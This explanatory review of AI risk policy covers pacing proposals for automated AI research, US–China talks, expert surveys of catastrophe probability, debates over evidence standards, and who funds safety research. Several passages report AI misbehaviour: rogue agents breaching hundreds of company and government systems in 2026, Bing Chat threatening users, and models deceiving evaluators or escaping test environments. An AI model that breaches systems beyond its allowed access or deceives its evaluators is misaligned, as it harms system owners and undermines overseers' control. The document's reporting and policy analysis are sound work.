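In July 2026 the idea of a slowdown gained support inside frontier AI companies. A week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, employees of these companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison (2026) put the number of signatories at 1,324, including Amodei of Anthropic and Pachocki of OpenAI. According to Notebookcheck, OpenAI and Anthropic then backed the statement as companies, and the signatories did not ask anyone to stop.

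The statement is about AI systems that do AI research. If they replaced human researchers, each generation of models could build the next, and progress might become too fast for people to supervise. When the think tank CSET brought experts together in July 2025, some expected this to happen, while others saw AI as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Institute for Progress, is the most detailed response to the statement and separates three claims. One of them, that companies are close to automating AI research, has some empirical support. On one open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had similar time. A simple forecast by the evaluator METR has AI doing over 99% of AI research tasks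 by 2032, and company leaders have named dates as early as 2028.

The other two claims, that automation would be dangerous and that pacing is the right response, rest more on argument than on data. In August 2026 Epoch AI's measurements showed no recent speed-up in capabilities, although Anthropic's own benchmarks showed one. Even full automation might only keep progress at its present rate, for instance if computing power ran short. Fist and colleagues also worry that a slowdown would delay medical and economic benefits, or that governments would regulate badly. They still want preparation to begin, partly because a frightened public might otherwise demand cruder measures, such as a ban on data centres.

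The Institute for Progress report proposes a conditional form of pacing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would work with companies and outside experts to decide which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and to set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and chips from that research to safety work, to strengthening society's defences or to spreading the benefits of existing models. Capabilities could still improve much faster than they do today. The guidelines would also specify how much human oversight automated research needs.

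The report gives no numerical thresholds, and setting them is the hardest part of the design. A threshold based on the share of research that AI does might be easy for a company to manipulate, while one based on dangerous capabilities has the testing problems described earlier. The best argument for the design is that people who disagree about the risk could still accept the same threshold, because those who think it will never be reached lose little by agreeing. But those same people have an equally good reason to want a threshold so high that it never applies.

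Fist and colleagues recommend raising the centre's budget to at least $84 million a year for this job, about eight times the current figure that LawAI reported. They also want a data centre where outsiders can verify every use of the chips, as a trial for later agreements.

Fist and colleagues' advice on China is in tension with the lesson Boudreaux and colleagues draw from the Baruch Plan. Fist and colleagues want the United States to tighten export controls and lengthen its lead to more than two years if possible, while preparing guidelines and verification jointly with China. Beijing could easily see an agreement offered from that position as a way to make the American lead permanent. The longer lead might also bring the time and influence they hope for, and the Baruch case cannot show which effect would be stronger.

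### What have governments and companies agreed to?

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI risks and to warn each other about incidents. In September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, negotiated for 12 hours in New York, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*. Bessent said the next step would be shared protocols for threats such as uncontrollable agents and the spread of biological weapons to terrorists.

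ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official texts. The two countries agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, meet again in November and set up a channel for reporting incidents, but neither text limits what either country may build. The wording is almost identical, except that the American text calls the subject "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI.

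An incident channel is a form of emergency response, a sixth function for which Maas and Villalobos found few proposals. They suggested a little-discussed model, the 1986 convention under which states notify each other of nuclear accidents, which was adopted five months after the Chernobyl disaster. The AI channel also followed a serious incident, the breach at Hugging Face, by about two months. This fits Zaidi and Dafoe's view that crises expand what is politically possible, though the breach was tiny compared with Chernobyl.

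Before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this. China's news agency quoted Xi more generally as wanting AI to remain under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). An unwritten promise that the two sides describe differently would be hard to enforce. Trump also said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

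The American and Chinese governments increasingly worry about the same dangers. *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, in the Indian Express, describes a nonbinding Chinese safety framework that mentions models improving themselves, deceiving evaluators and escaping from test environments. China's binding rules let regulators inspect training data and algorithms, but they apply to companies that offer AI to the public. Amodei has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, with continuing access during training. Neither country requires this, although an agreement on pacing would probably need something like it.

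Companies have gone further than governments in one respect, because OpenAI has paused. Altman said that the July breach forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This pause and the one OpenAI announced during Florida's lawsuit show that a leading developer can stop for a while and survive commercially. They are weak evidence that pacing could work between rivals, since OpenAI acted alone and its competitors were free to continue.

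The president would probably veto a law requiring every American company to slow down. Wiblin assesses the chances of overriding that veto after the November 2026 elections, in which Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. An override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even if every Democrat voted in favour, supporters would need up to 40 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Wiblin guesses that winning them over would take another event at least as shocking as the Hugging Face breach, and advises people to draft good legislation before it happens.

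## What have surveys and experiments found?

The case for a halt, a safety budget or a liability cap depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is. AI has not yet caused one, so nobody can work out a rate from past cases. Researchers have instead asked experts for estimates, and have asked the public what they fear and which rules they want.

### An expert panel on 24 risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks, from discrimination to AI that pursues its own goals. The core team, based at MIT and the University of Queensland, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

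For each risk in their own field, the experts spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how much harm they expected by 2030. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a comparable harm that is harder to count, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

On average, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks if governments and companies carry on as they are. Their estimates are highest for AI with dangerous capabilities (21.5%) and for weapons and cyberattacks (21%). With "pragmatic mitigations", the average estimate stays above 10% for five risks: the same two, environmental harm, the centralisation of power, and inequality and unemployment. It doesn't fall below 5% for any of the 24.

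With mitigations, the figure for competitive races falls from about 17% to 7%, one of the largest drops. The experts may think that ordinary policy can make a race less intense, but Saeri and colleagues point out that a high figure also has more room to fall. Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations only as pragmatic and cost-effective efforts, so each expert could have imagined different policies. The results are therefore little help in choosing between licences, audits and liability.

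### Why nobody should add the figures up

Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts for an overall probability of catastrophe, and in their press release on GlobeNewswire (2026) they advised against calculating one. The 18 risks of more than 10% each cannot simply be added, because the total would exceed 180%. If each risk were exactly 10% and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. But the categories overlap. For example, a terrorist who made a virus with AI's help could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If the experts mostly had the same few disasters in mind for every category, the overall chance could be little higher than the largest single figure, 21.5%.

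Each figure is also a mean, which a few very worried experts can raise a lot. If nine experts say 2% and a tenth says 90%, the mean is almost 11% but the median is 2%. This matters here because the panel disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe is.

The financial threshold may also be easier to reach than it sounds. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. An expert could reach $100 billion by adding up five years of losses at that rate, without assuming any single disaster, although AI is responsible for only part of those losses.

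### Does it matter which experts answer?

The panellists work on AI risk. The team invited 826 people, directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. Only 34 to 163 people rated any one risk, because experts answered only for their own fields. Someone who chose to specialise in AI-assisted weapons probably already thought them dangerous. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and add that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) do.

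The Forecasting Research Institute runs a different panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026, its median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such an event happened, the experts gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance by 2031. The Delphi panel gave several individual risks a higher chance than that, even though its threshold was a million deaths rather than 50. Some of the gap comes from comparing means with medians, and some from the Delphi study's inclusion of harms to democracy and privacy, which LEAP's question left out. The rest probably reflects who was on each panel.

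An audience at Harvard provides a more extreme case. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares people at a public event on the subject with AI researchers who had answered a similar question in 2023. Before the event, the audience's median estimate of the risk was in the 40–60% band, against 5% for the researchers. The questions were worded slightly differently and AI had improved in the meantime, but the audience had also chosen to attend an event about extinction, so it was not a random sample.

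### "What worries you most?" and "How likely is it?"

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers with papers at leading AI venues. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording.

A survey from University College London seems to contradict this. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked AI researchers in mid-2024 to name their biggest worry. Only 3.4% of the 3,718 answers mentioned existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. O'Donovan and colleagues see the results as a corrective to AI safety researchers' attention to long-term risks, and as a sign that most researchers regard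 AI as a normal technology.

Both results can be true. Suppose every researcher gives extinction a 5% chance and a flood of disinformation a 90% chance, and names disinformation as their greatest worry. Nobody would name existential risk, yet the median estimate for extinction would be 5%. Grace and colleagues found something close to this among their respondents, 86% of whom said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The Delphi experts also ranked risks differently by concern and by expected severity. Overreliance on AI came eighth when they chose the three risks that concerned them most, but twentieth by expected severity.

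The 3.4% also depends partly on how the London team sorted the answers. With 51 categories, even the most common worry got only about a tenth of the answers. Separate categories covered "alignment and control" (4%), "advanced AI" (2%) and "disempowerment" (1%). Adding these to existential risk gives at most 10.4%, and probably less, since one answer could count in up to three categories. Karanam explains in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the team valued the answers as evidence of researchers' perceptions, not as predictions.

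So the survey is good evidence that most AI researchers are not preoccupied with extinction, but weak evidence that they think it very unlikely. The people who answered may also differ from those who didn't, since the response rate was 7.6%, compared with 15% in the survey by Grace and colleagues.

### How stable are the probabilities?

Small changes in a question can change the answers substantially. Grace and colleagues asked one group of researchers how likely AI advances in general were to cause extinction or disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. They asked another group about the same outcome caused by humans' inability to control AI, and the median was 10%. The second event is only one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. Each researcher saw only one version of the question, so the inconsistency is between the two groups' medians rather than within any one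 person's answers.

Their answers about timing were even less consistent. They gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047, but put the automation of every occupation at 2116. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich doubted that most respondents to such surveys analyze the risks carefully.

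Reporting can also introduce errors. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise an early LEAP result after critics noticed that panellists had been asked to predict other people's answers, as readers discuss under the Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

### A forecasting tournament and its successors

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the Institute tried to get better estimates by having 89 experts and 80 superforecasters argue over their forecasts. It rewarded them for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The AI experts still put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%, while the superforecasters put it at about 0.4%.

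The Forecasting Research Institute then had 22 people who disagreed about AI risk discuss their reasons. The concerned group, all subject experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The groups remained this far apart after hearing each other's arguments, so an average of their answers would hide the main finding, which is how much they disagree.

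By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had known answers. The Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well and that both had beaten educated members of the public. Both groups had also underestimated AI progress. These results therefore give no clear reason to prefer either group's long-term forecasts.

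Forecasts about mathematics have since moved towards faster progress. In 2023, researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues expected AI to take until 2050 to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of mathematical questions. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The two forecasts are not strictly comparable, because only the second counts substantial help.

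LEAP's experts think AI progress and risk are linked, so underestimating progress matters for forecasts of risk. In the 2026 survey, they estimated the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years.

| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

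These figures are far below the Delphi panel's, mainly because the threshold is about 800 million deaths instead of one million. In the slow case, AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid case it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. If forecasters keep underestimating AI progress, and are right that faster progress raises the danger, their overall risk estimates will be too low.

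The median expert on LEAP's panel gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict an AI system's first release on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the Commerce Department issued the order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order did not restrict a first release, because both models were already out, but it came much sooner than most panellists seem to have expected anything similar.

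### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Some critics say that warnings about extinction distract from present harms such as bias and deepfakes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated what AI might do.

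The existential headlines made people take existential risk more seriously. Ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall, and in February ratings of AI's capability to cause them rose by 0.18 points.

The May experiment is the best evidence for the critics. People who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. In the larger June experiment, the same rating was 0.11 points higher, too little to distinguish from no change. A small distraction effect is still possible, but Hoes and Gilardi did not find reliable evidence of one. In June, participants in every group considered immediate harms more likely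 than existential ones.

The experiments measured ratings after a single set of headlines, not after years of news coverage. Respondents can also rate themselves more worried about everything at once, whereas a legislature that spends time on one bill has less for others. The critics' argument is largely about such limits. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides it into claims that talk of existential risk attracts investment, makes technology executives more prominent and lets companies steer the debate towards the future. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that Hoes and Gilardi's results leave open what happens to funding and regulatory attention. Answering that would require studying budgets, hearings and newspapers.

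### Support for rules, and how much people care

AI experts widely agree about what developers should do. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Jonas Schuett and colleagues sent 50 statements about safety practices to 92 leading experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. On average, the 51 who replied agreed with every statement, and 98% supported risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities and outside audits.

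The first two practices are now common in company frameworks and state laws. Audits are not common in either, and legislators in California and New York removed them from their bills despite near-unanimous support among experts. A survey whose respondents approve of all 50 proposals also gives little guidance on which to adopt first. Saeri and colleagues suggest a further Delphi study to compare mitigations by effectiveness and practicality.

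The wider AI research community is more divided. In Grace and colleagues' survey, 70% of respondents wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more. But when asked what speed of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% of respondents chose slower, 38% faster and 27% the current speed. Support for safety research therefore does not reliably indicate support for a pause.

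The public seems to want more regulation too. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 58% of American adults and 56% of AI experts were more worried that the government would do too little to regulate AI than that it would go too far. The public is also more pessimistic about AI than the researchers are. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 9% of AI researchers thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of the public in an official British survey in 2023.

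None of these findings show how much people care about regulating AI. It takes no effort to tell a pollster that AI needs more rules, and many people who say so may never think about it when they vote. The London survey illustrates this difference between support and concern among researchers. Only 4% named regulation as their greatest worry, including people who feared too much of it.

Clearer Thinking came closer to measuring strength of feeling when it asked Americans in October 2025 how concerned they were about 16 AI issues. Three quarters of respondents had an average rating above "somewhat concerned", and the median respondent was between "somewhat" and "moderately" concerned. These ratings suggest real but not intense worry, and do not show how concern about AI compares with concern about rent or health care. A better test would make people choose, for example between candidates who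 differ on AI and on taxes, or between stricter AI rules and cheaper services.

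## Is the evidence strong enough to guide policy?

Researchers usually judge a policy by comparing what happens with and without it. For example, they can count road deaths before and after a speed limit is lowered to see whether the change saves lives. They can't do this for rules against an AI catastrophe, because AI has not caused one yet. Suppose a licensing law halved the yearly chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of going 20 years without one would rise from about 82% to 90%, so 20 safe years would be weak evidence that the law had worked.

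The case for every policy instrument depends on indirect evidence, such as formal models, historical analogies and expert opinion. Researchers disagree about whether such evidence is enough to act on.

### A critical review of 81 articles

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for unstated assumptions in academic articles on existential risk from AI. On 27 September 2024 they searched two journal indexes, Scopus and Web of Science, for articles that combined AI with terms such as "existential risk" or "human extinction", or that mentioned rogue or uncontrollable AI. The search found 233 articles, including 45 duplicates. They kept 110 after reading the abstracts, and at least two of the three researchers read each of these in full. They then dropped 29 that did not fit their criteria, which left 81.

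Many of the articles define AI through competition with humans. They cite the Turing test or victories at chess and Go, and infer general ability from success at narrow tasks. A considerable share connect loss of control with consciousness or sentience, often assuming that these will emerge as algorithms improve. Estimates of dates and probabilities are common, and Bareis and colleagues think these estimates make guesses seem more precise than they are. Almost none of the articles discuss what AI development depends on, such as chips, investment and politics.

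Bareis and colleagues conclude that the literature makes "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims". The philosopher Leonard Dung argues in one article that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Another article recommends that people start thinking of humanoid robots as humanity's heirs. David Thorstad, in one of the few exceptions, argues that predictions of an intelligence explosion ignore slowing progress in hardware and falling research productivity.

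The criticism seems fair for some of these articles, but Bareis and colleagues do not report how many of the 81 make each mistake. The usual argument about loss of control also doesn't depend on machines being conscious, so someone can reject every claim about machine sentience and still accept it.

The decision to include only peer-reviewed articles matters even more, because it leaves out the grey literature, where much of the work on policy appears. Sastry and colleagues' paper on computing power, for example, is almost entirely about chips, factories and electricity, the conditions that Bareis and colleagues found missing. That finding therefore describes a set of journal articles, not the whole field. Bareis and colleagues also excluded many critics, who, they acknowledge, seem to publish elsewhere. They had expected the two indexes to guarantee careful scrutiny, but if they are right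 about the quality of the articles, peer review was a weaker filter than they had assumed.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make a more detailed case against using these probabilities. They start from the principle that a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people could accept. They argue that a probability can provide one only if the forecaster can explain where it came from, and they see only three ways to do that.

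One way to estimate a risk is to count past cases, as car insurers do with the accident records of similar drivers. Extinction from AI has no similar cases. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither helps much in estimating whether people will build a superintelligent system and lose control of it.

A forecaster could also derive the probability from a theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how size relates to frequency, so they can estimate the chance of an impact large enough to threaten humanity. No comparable theory connects technical progress and politics to extinction by AI.

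That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records, which normally help people decide whom to believe, can't help here. In their thought experiment, one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. Under one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better, because their forecasts differ only for rare events, and then only slightly.

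This overstates the difficulty, because an evaluator can score forecasts of rare events separately. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, that is good evidence that 1% was too high, since there would be only about a 5% chance of this result if 1% were correct. The harder problem is that someone good at forecasting bank failures or rare storms may have no special skill at forecasting extinction from AI.

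Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. They conclude that governments should choose policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, saying that such restrictions would probably increase existential risk.

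A reader of the essay objected to this last claim because, if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anybody can know that a restriction would increase it.

A decision not to act also depends on an estimate of the risk. Suppose a rule costs $10 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk of a $10 trillion disaster. The rule is worth its cost if the chance of the disaster is above 1%. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower, even if it never states a figure. The medians in the tournament were 3% and 0.4%, so the rule would be worth its cost under one and not under the other.

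Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. This is a defensible default, but it is a moral principle, not a finding about the risk. It is less convincing when the people who take a risk impose it on everyone else, as Dafoe and Weil say AI developers do.

Legislators most need to know how much a particular rule would reduce the risk, and even an accurate estimate of the overall risk would leave that out. Another reader of the essay pointed out that AI has no clear baseline for measuring that reduction. Astronomers can calculate the risk an asteroid would pose if nobody tried to divert it. But AI companies try to make their systems controllable as a normal part of developing a product, so the risk "if nobody acts" is hard even to define.

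The estimates show that many informed people take the danger seriously, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that people mostly use them to show this. But the estimates are too unreliable to determine how much to spend on safety or how long a pause should last.

### How much evidence should a rule need?

If the probabilities can't settle the matter, governments could wait for better evidence, but *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that waiting can prevent that evidence from appearing. The paper criticizes, among others, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 co-authors, who wrote that the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy". Governor Newsom had also asked for empirical evidence when he vetoed SB 1047.

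Casper and colleagues argue that the available evidence is biased, partly because companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on what went wrong. Researchers also study harms that are easy to measure more than other harms. And a system can look safe until it fails. The space shuttle Challenger made nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986, and those successes were one reason engineers neglected the warnings.

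Industries have also used demands for proof to delay regulation. In 1965, for example, a doctor told the US Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

The danger was real in all these cases, so they don't show how often early warnings are wrong. Acting on weak research can also do harm. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, describe a 2010 economics paper that linked high public debt to slow growth. Governments used it to support spending cuts, but researchers who tried to repeat the analysis found errors and missing data, and no general link between high debt and slow growth. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams want AI researchers to register their predictions before an experiment, use larger samples and publish negative results. These practices would help answer questions that experiments can settle, such as whether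 a safeguard works, but would not help estimate the probability of extinction.

Casper and colleagues propose treating two kinds of rule differently. Substantive rules limit what developers can do, like a ban on a food ingredient, while process rules govern how they do it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule now, because the rule will help produce the missing evidence.

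They list 15 suitable measures, including model registration, independent risk assessments and incident reports. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States only one, a government AI institute. Many of the measures require developers to keep records. Companies otherwise have a reason not to, since lawyers warn engineers that a written note about a danger could help the other side in court.

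Bommasani and a larger group published a more detailed proposal in July 2025 that comes close to the same position. They recommend tests before release, more public disclosure and monitoring of how released models affect society. They also recommend legal protection for outside researchers, who risk losing their accounts or facing legal action if they try to break a model's safeguards. The group acknowledges that the tobacco industry exploited uncertainty, and cites Casper and colleagues' paper. It also discloses several authors' ties to companies, after Casper and colleagues criticised the 2024 article for omitting them. Bommasani and Casper later both belonged to the writing group of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

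The two groups still differ in emphasis when evidence is thin. Bommasani's group wants more research on marginal risk, the risk AI adds to that of existing tools such as search engines, and wants governments to prioritize measures backed by good evidence. Casper and colleagues argue that a lack of evidence does not necessarily rule out even a substantive rule. Neither group specifies how much evidence would be enough, but Bommasani's group suggests deciding in advance which findings would lead to which response. Fist and colleagues' thresholds for pacing would work in much the same way.

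The evidence is strong enough by either group's standard to justify disclosure duties like California's, which cost large companies fairly little and would be useful even if the catastrophic risk turned out to be small. The evidence for a halt lasting decades is much weaker, so its supporters must rely on the argument that waiting for proof could be fatal. Process rules may not resolve that disagreement, because even honest reports of test results do not close the evaluation gap.

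### Learning from disasters that have not happened

Researchers can study near misses, which Weil's proposal for punitive damages relies on. But it is hard to judge how close an incident came to disaster, because one person may see it as a warning and another as proof that the safeguards worked.

Researchers can also break a catastrophe down into steps and measure the ones that already happen. For a large cyberattack, they could measure how often AI finds a usable software flaw and how quickly companies repair it. A government could then aim for an intermediate outcome, such as faster repairs, and check whether its policy achieved it. But any estimate of the probability of the whole chain depends heavily on guesses about steps nobody has observed. If a catastrophe requires five steps and each has a 50% chance once the previous ones have happened, the chance of the catastrophe is about 3%.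 If each step has an 80% chance, it is about 33%.

Scenarios describe a possible course of events in enough detail to show who would have to make which decisions, and when. This makes them useful for emergency exercises like those Mengesha proposes. They are less useful as forecasts, because each extra detail can make a scenario more convincing but makes it less likely to come true as written.

In a pre-mortem, a group assumes that something has gone badly wrong and works backwards to explain why. A team at Harvard's Belfer Center published one in October 2026 about a hypothetical major terrorist attack that AI had helped make possible. Casper, a member of the team, explained in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that they wanted to help prevent such an attack or, failing that, to better inform the debate afterwards. The team defined a major attack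 as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, which are thresholds similar to those in laws on frontier AI.

The team thinks the model involved would probably be either a closed model with poor safeguards or an open model, whose weights anyone can download. The developer of a closed model can combine safety training with monitoring its users, and Casper considers the best current combinations strong, though not perfect. Open models have far fewer reliable safeguards, so governments would have to depend more on decisions made before release and on defences elsewhere in society.

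A pre-mortem cannot show how likely an attack is, because it starts by assuming the attack happens. Casper thinks credible risks exist now or will within a year or two, but he bases this on trends in AI capabilities. His prediction that an open model may match the hacking abilities of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026 is easy to check.

Some terrorism researchers are more sceptical. Homeland Security News Wire's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* summarises an article that found limited evidence that generative AI significantly improves terrorists' operations. The article argues that terrorists have historically preferred cheap, reliable tools. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* also expects gradual change. It repeats word for word the article's complaint about worst-case speculation, so the two are not fully independent.

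Newer evidence weakens the claim that the threat is mostly hypothetical. Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* describes interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian jihadist group that has used leading AI systems in its operations since 2023. The interviewer notes that such cases have not amounted to a mass-casualty attack. Interviews also can't establish how effective the group would have been without AI. They support the view that AI helps terrorists gradually, but don't show whether it could help them cause a catastrophe.

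### What did the incidents of 2026 confirm?

According to the Harvard Gazette, rogue AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google breached hundreds of company and government systems in the United States and Australia in 2026. The breaches confirmed that agents can cause trouble in real computer systems in ways their developers did not intend.

The cause is more open to dispute. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) treats the Hugging Face breach as mainly a failure of containment and deployment, because the operators had not reliably enforced any limits on the agents. The UN's scientific panel also counted the agents' misaligned goal and their capabilities as factors. These accounts are compatible but suggest different priorities. If containment is the main problem, any organisation can improve its own security without owning a frontier model, and rules about public release come too late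 for a model still under evaluation. If the agents' goals are the main problem, better containment helps only as long as they can't get around it.

The incidents did not confirm that AI will permanently escape control or kill large numbers of people. They also provide little evidence about biological and chemical weapons, where Casper says there have been no major incidents so far. And they did not test most of the proposed rules, so they can't show whether licences or audits would have prevented the incidents.

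The more surprising the breaches would be if AI were fairly safe, the more they should raise someone's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Suppose a person puts that chance at 1% and thinks such breaches are twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, they should raise their estimate to about 2%. People who see AI as a normal technology also expect accidents and then repairs, so the breaches do little to settle their disagreement with those who fear extinction.

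Before the summer's breaches, the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model had already led top AI companies to restrict their own models more tightly, according to AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*. The announcement also prompted some people in government and think tanks who usually oppose regulation to consider requiring approval for frontier models. Evidence of a dangerous capability was enough to change their positions, even though it could not show how likely a catastrophe was.

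Researchers will learn more from future incidents if they can calculate the rate of incidents per agent. If breaches rose from ten a year to a hundred while companies ran ten times as many agents, that rate would not have changed. California's yearly reports should provide some official counts, but researchers will also need figures on how much companies use their agents.

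## Who pays for the research, and does it change policy?

A few wealthy donors pay for much of the research on what could go wrong with AI. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures.

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that technical safety alone received $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. If both documents count grants the same way, about $194 million of the 2025 total went to everything other than technical safety. Neither document gives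 a total for governance.

Single grants give a rough idea of the difference in scale between governance and technical safety funding. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, a copy of the funder's record, lists $11.5 million over two years for the think tank whose researchers proposed checking where chips are. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, offered most projects between $200,000 and $2 million a year. In technical safety, Coefficient recently approved $160 million for one new organisation, led by Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the debate proposal described in the first section.

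*A genealogy of AI safety*, a forum post based on a table of 323 events, compares funding for AI governance and technical safety. It reports a 46-fold rise in governance grants, from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, when technical safety received $24.6 million. But its figures omit 2019, the year Open Philanthropy gave $55 million over five years to found CSET at Georgetown University. Governance funding has therefore been much less steady than the figures suggest.

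### How many separate sources are there?

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), compiled by an organisation that makes small grants itself, lists 13 funders of AI safety. Its figures combine technical and governance work, and many are best guesses.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected for 2026 | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Moskovitz and Tuna |
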